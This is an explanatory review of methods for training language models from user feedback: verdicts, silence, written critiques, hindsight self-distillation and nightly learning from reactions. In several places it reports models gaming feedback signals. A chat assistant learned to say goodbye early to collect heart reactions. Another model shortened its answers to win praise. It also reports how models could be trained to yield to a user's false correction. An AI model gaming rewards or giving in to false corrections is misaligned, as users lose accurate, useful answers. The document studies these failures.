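MacGlashan and colleagues described this pattern in 2017 as policy-dependent feedback. As Zhang and colleagues explain, a person may greatly reward a learner for an action that is slightly better than usual but still not the best, then stop once the action has become a habit. The feedback then measures the action's advantage over what the learner normally does. MacGlashan's method, COACH, uses the person's feedback directly as the advantage in reinforcement learning. When praise fades, the updates shrink and the learner keeps what it has learned. A method that treats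 the feedback as a fixed reward would start to rate the action as worthless.

A thumbs-down may likewise mean "worse than I expect from this assistant". If so, its meaning depends on the version of the model the user had been talking to, and an old label can be misleading when developers use it to train a newer model. Chen, Zheng and Zhu found that the same voters became harsher on unchanged models, which suggests that something like this happens with language models.

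### What silence means

A learner that knows its teacher's habits can also learn from a lack of feedback. Loftin and colleagues found that some trainers mainly reward correct actions and ignore mistakes, while others mainly punish, and they built learners that take silence into account. Suppose an answer has a 50% chance of being right. If the trainer praises 80% of right answers and never comments on wrong ones, silence lowers that chance to 17%. If the trainer instead criticises 80% of wrong answers and never comments on right ones, silence raises it to 83%.

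Instructions can also change what silence means. In an experiment described by Zhang and colleagues, Cederborg and colleagues told some trainers that the agent would take silence as positive and told others that it would take silence as negative. To perform well, the agent had to interpret silence the way its trainer had been told it would.

When chatbot users leave a message unrated, it probably means very little for most of them. BlenderBot's unrated messages were about as likely to be good as its messages overall, yet Meta's later training on heart reactions counted the lack of a heart against a response.

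### What preference losses keep

Reward models and DPO infer what annotators prefer using the Bradley–Terry formula, which treats a choice as fallible evidence about hidden scores. But they assume that every annotator chooses in the same way, and the usual loss discards how strong the preference was and whether the annotator wanted something different from both responses.

KTO uses labels on single responses, but its reference point doesn't depend on what the user expected. Like COACH, PPO and GRPO use an advantage, but their baselines come from rewards rather than the person's expectations. None of these standard losses accounts for why the user probably rejected a response or how often that user normally gives feedback.

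The closest parallel to the dog that never goes home is Meta's assistant trained on heart reactions, which said goodbye too early. Users who sent a heart at the end of a conversation may have meant that they were satisfied with it, but the assistant learned to get hearts by saying goodbye.

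## What is gained when the rejection comes with a reason?

When people can give a learner any feedback they like, they mix verdicts with explanations. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) paired 208 people as teachers and learners in an online game. In each round, the learner had eight seconds to steer a robot around a board and collect coloured shapes, each worth between −10 and 10 points. Only the teacher could see these values, and after the round they could write anything in a chat box. The researchers sorted the messages into three kinds.

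| Kind of feedback | Share of rounds | Example from the game | The same kind, for "Sydney" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluative (judges what the learner did) | 63% | "Not a good move" | "That's wrong" |
| Descriptive (explains what is good or bad) | 34% | "I think Yellow is bad" | "The capital isn't the largest city" |
| Imperative (names what the learner should have done) | 6% | "Top left would have been better" | "You should have said Canberra" |

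Some rounds contained more than one kind of feedback. Teachers tended to start with descriptions and switch to plain verdicts as the learner improved. They rarely gave instructions, probably because a good route is hard to put into words.

Sumers and colleagues also wrote programs that learned the values of the shapes from these messages. If the learner collects a pink square and a yellow circle and the teacher writes "Not a good move", the program lowers its estimate of both. If the teacher writes "Yellow is bad", the program lowers its estimate only for yellow, and that lesson still applies on the next board. When the best program learned from one kind of message at a time, it earned 58% of the maximum score from descriptions, 50% from verdicts and 32% from instructions. An instruction about one board probably helps little on the next, just as the answer "Canberra" doesn't help with the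 capital of Turkey.

### Rereading an answer in hindsight

Chatbot users also give more detailed feedback than approval or rejection, and a model can often correct itself after reading it. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) turn this ability into a training signal in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*. In their example, a user asks for a YES or NO only on whether water is wet. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user replies, "I said YES or NO only."

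The researchers put the user's reply into the original prompt, with a note that it is a future message and should guide the answer. They don't ask for a new answer. The model rereads its old one and computes the probability of each token again, now that it has the complaint. Each token's advantage is

log(probability with the user's reply) − log(probability without it)

Suppose the probabilities change as follows.

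| Token | Without the reply | With the reply | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.60 | 0.70 | +0.15 |
| the comma | 0.50 | 0.02 | −3.22 |
| water | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.29 |

Training then makes "YES" slightly more likely and the comma much less likely, whereas an ordinary penalty on the whole answer would make "YES" less likely too. Averaged over answers that the model samples itself, these updates move its entire next-token distribution towards the one it has after seeing the complaint. This is called self-distillation, because the model learns from its own predictions to respond as if it had already seen the complaint. The complaint therefore also determines where the lost probability goes. Here it moves from the comma to ending the answer, because the model would stop after "YES" if it had seen the complaint.

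If a model names Sydney as Australia's capital and the user replies "No, it's Canberra", the hindsight distribution favours Canberra even if the model didn't know the capital. The model has to supply the correct city itself if the user writes only "wrong".

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on 14,000 real conversations containing about 50,000 user replies. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the original answers, so the data were off-policy. The table shows scores for two of the models before and after training.

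| Test | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| General requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 37.9 → 46.1 | 49.3 → 51.9 |
| Precise instructions (IFEval) | 81.9 → 83.2 | 83.9 → 85.0 |
| Hard mathematics and coding (Arena-Hard) | 9.0 → 7.8 | 14.0 → 15.5 |
| Creative writing (Arena-Hard) | 8.0 → 7.9 | 13.7 → 16.2 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 58.1 → 58.0 | 62.5 → 63.3 |

The larger model improved on everything tested. The smaller one got better at following requests but worse at mathematics and coding. Two versions of Olmo 3 gained at most 1.8 points on any test. The researchers think the method works best when a model can reliably interpret the replies.

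Training Qwen3-4B to imitate GPT's answers cut its first score from 37.9 to 18.9, so the gains didn't come from copying those answers. Unrelated replies did little harm, since the advantages stayed close to zero when a user followed a request for an email with "What is 27*4?". But a control run with replies swapped between conversations would show more directly how much the users' words contributed.

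Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) got weaker results in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, when they tested the same method with simulated users. The method raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 49.2 to 49.6 but lowered a 14-billion-parameter Ministral model's score from 49.8 to 48.7.

What the model reads in hindsight seems to matter a lot, and a reason can be more useful than the right answer. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, compared a critique that follows the model's own steps with a complete reference solution. Training with the critique scored 5.3 points higher than training with the reference solution and 16.1 points higher than GRPO. A reference solution almost always differs in wording and approach, so it pushes the model to change even the steps it got right, while the critique changes only the tokens where the reasoning fails.

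Another option is to have the model write a second attempt after the critique, then train it to produce that attempt on its first try, as in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026).

### Asking for the response that would earn praise

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, train on bad responses without lowering the probability of any of them. They place the feedback before the prompt and train the model to imitate the response that received it. For a question about Australia's capital, the model learns to write "Sydney" after the words "incorrect answer" and "Canberra" after "correct and clear". After training, they put praise before every prompt, and the model writes the kind of response that would receive that praise.

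With perfect training, the probability of a response is proportional to

(probability under the reference model) × (probability that the response would receive this feedback)

In the running example, the reference model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.30. Suppose a reviewer writes "correct and clear" on 80% of "Canberra" answers and 5% of the others. Putting that phrase before the question raises the probability of "Canberra" to 0.87. The model must already produce the right answer sometimes, because the phrase doesn't supply it.

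Luo and colleagues tested training on written feedback in mathematics with Qwen2.5-7B. They used GPT-5-nano as the reviewer because human feedback is expensive and hard to standardise. The model first learned from stored responses and their reviews, then repeatedly wrote new responses conditioned on praise and learned from fresh reviews of those. Its average accuracy over five tests rose from 27.0% to 38.7%. GRPO, using numerical scores from the same reviewer, reached 38.4%, so using written feedback instead of scores made almost no difference to accuracy here.

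Training on written feedback made the model easier to steer. On one test it solved 68.5% of problems when the prompt began with praise and 17.1% when it began with harsh criticism. However, the reviewer praised short solutions for being concise, and the next round of training made them even shorter. The researchers had to remove comments about length to keep training stable.

### The user's words and the model's interpretation

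Don-Yehiya and colleagues come closest to separating the two. Their experiment with planted errors also tested feedback that named the problem without giving the fix. The table shows, in percentage points, how much feedback raised the share of errors each model fixed.

| What the feedback revealed | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| That something was wrong | 3 | 10 |
| What was wrong | 6 | 17 |
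| How to fix it | 9 | 32 |

Each extra piece of information in the feedback added about the same amount to Gemini's gain, while nearly half of Qwen's gain came only when the feedback contained the fix. Gemini could already repair the great majority of the errors without feedback. A weaker model gains more from a reason and needs a more explicit one. These proportions may not hold in training.

In the game with the coloured shapes, a program that read beyond the literal meaning of messages scored higher than one that didn't, even when the words were the same. Sumers and colleagues built one program that took messages literally and another that made two assumptions about how people talk. If a teacher wrote only "pink circles", the second program treated this as approval and lowered its estimates of any shapes the teacher hadn't mentioned. From identical descriptions, the literal program earned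 41% of the maximum score and the second earned 58%. With live teachers, the second program earned 42.8%, nearly as much as human learners at 44.3%, although the humans could also see their scores.

A written reason may also make a separate score unnecessary. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a small reward model learned to imitate a stronger grader. It closed about 80% of the performance gap whether it trained on the grader's comments alone or on the comments, reasoning and score together.

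A reason for the rejection helps most when it contains something the model couldn't have worked out, such as the right city or what this user wanted. When the model could have found the mistake itself, a reason mainly helps it locate the mistake.

### When the reason makes training worse

Liu and colleagues found that learning from complaints can backfire. They trained two smaller models either on GPT-4o-mini's rewrites of answers that had drawn complaints or on new answers it wrote without seeing the complaints. The results below come from one source of conversations.

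| Model and test | Before training | Fresh answers | Rewrites that used the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, short questions | 6.09 | 6.38 | 6.86 |
| Mistral-7B, short questions | 3.09 | 5.77 | 6.32 |
| Vicuna-7B, realistic tasks | 26.0 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral-7B, realistic tasks | −19.0 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Don-Yehiya and colleagues showed that AI judges overlook some corrections, but the same judge scored both tests and favoured the rewrites on the short questions. Liu and colleagues suggest another explanation. The realistic tasks state clearly what the user wants, and a model trained to guess unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

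Li and colleagues try to prevent this by splitting each complaint into parts and sorting the parts into three types. A "Fix", such as a factual correction, is something every acceptable answer to the original request must satisfy. A "Spec", such as a wish for a kitchen analogy, only narrows the choice among acceptable answers. Anything else, including a new request, is "Null". Under this scheme, only Fixes should change the model's default behaviour. When Qwen3-8B classified real feedback, it labelled 19% of the parts Fix, 43% Spec and 38% Null.

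The method trains the model on the fixes and trains a separate add-on to decide when a Spec suits a new request. With simulated feedback, it raised the Ministral model's average score from 49.8 to 53.2. Teaching the model both fixes and Specs as default behaviour gave 51.1, slightly less than the 51.4 from leaving the Specs out.

Mistaken users are a harder problem. Suppose the model correctly says "Canberra" and the user replies, "No, it's Sydney." A thumbs-down would make the right answer less likely, but this reply also supplies a wrong answer to replace it. If the model gives in when it reads the reply, self-distillation would train it to say "Sydney." Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method can't distinguish honest feedback from attempts to manipulate the model. The method also changes the model quickly. After only 50 exchanges with a simulated user who liked short, casual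 answers, the trained model beat the original in over 85% of comparisons.

### What a reason costs

Developers don't have to pay users for follow-up messages, but they do have to find the useful ones. The 14,000 conversations came from a collection that kept about 3% of the original chats, chosen for signs of feedback. When Kleine Buening and colleagues instead used a random sample of the same size, Qwen3-8B's gain on general requests fell from 2.6 points to 1.4, and its mathematics and coding score dropped slightly.

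Automatic sorting also makes many mistakes. Liu and colleagues labelled every user message in 108 conversations and asked GPT-4o-mini to pick out the feedback. The model found 36% of the feedback, and 39% of the messages it picked weren't feedback. A menu of reasons like BlenderBot 3's would be easier to process, but users can't use it to give a correction the designers didn't foresee.

Simulated complaints are easy to produce but probably more useful than the ones real users write. Li and colleagues found fully usable feedback in 97% of tasks with simulated users and 50% of those with real ones. In a smaller version of Luo and colleagues' experiment, comments in the style of an ordinary user gave an average of 32.8%, compared with 35.3% for comments in the style of a professional reviewer. GPT-5-nano wrote both kinds of comment, so the comparison doesn't include the mistakes and changes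 of subject found in real chats.

### Learning from reactions every night

When a model keeps learning from users, small errors in interpreting their reactions can build up. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) followed small models over weeks of nightly training. In the main experiments, a model with 0.6 billion parameters attempted 30 tasks a day in a simulated shop, and a simulated user reacted to each attempt. A second, frozen model classified each reaction as approval, a clear complaint or unclear, without seeing the attempt. After approval, the first model trained on that attempt overnight. After a clear complaint, it retried the task with the user's comment as a hint. Unclear reactions were not used for training.

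An early version of the reader scored politeness as approval. In one case, the shopper wanted loafers and the model bought nothing, but the shopper thanked it warmly for trying, and the reader gave this the top score. Three of five runs collapsed after learning from one to three such failures on the first night.

Kongsilp then built a reader that first checks whether the reaction is a clear verdict. It mistook 1.0% of polite complaints and farewells for success, down from 15.8%. After two weeks, four of five runs scored between 53 and 60 out of 100, close to the 63 scored by models trained on the true outcomes. The fifth had collapsed after one misread farewell. By day 60, the four had fallen to between 9 and 22, while the models trained on true outcomes still scored 62.

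At most 10% of the lessons in those four runs were failures, so bad lessons don't easily explain the decline. The cautious reader accepted only about two lessons a day, a tenth as many as the true outcomes provided, but other runs with even fewer lessons kept their gains for two weeks. Kongsilp leaves the cause open. The task was also narrow, since the models mostly learned to complete a purchase.

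Feedback can't reveal a mistake the user doesn't know about, however well the model interprets it. In a customer-service test, customers couldn't see whether the agent had changed their booking correctly, and they sincerely thanked it when it had failed. Such failures made up 80% of the conversations it learned from. After training, a 1.7-billion-parameter model completed 4% of test tasks, down from 23%. Training on true outcomes also lowered the rate, to 13%, so misplaced thanks may explain only part of the fall.

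*Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) describes a safer way to use reactions. The main reward still comes from checking the finished task, but training also uses the user's next message to help judge the steps before it. This improved average performance across nine kinds of customer-service task for models with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters. The gains came mostly from telecom support, where users' reactions were informative, and performance fell in some other areas.
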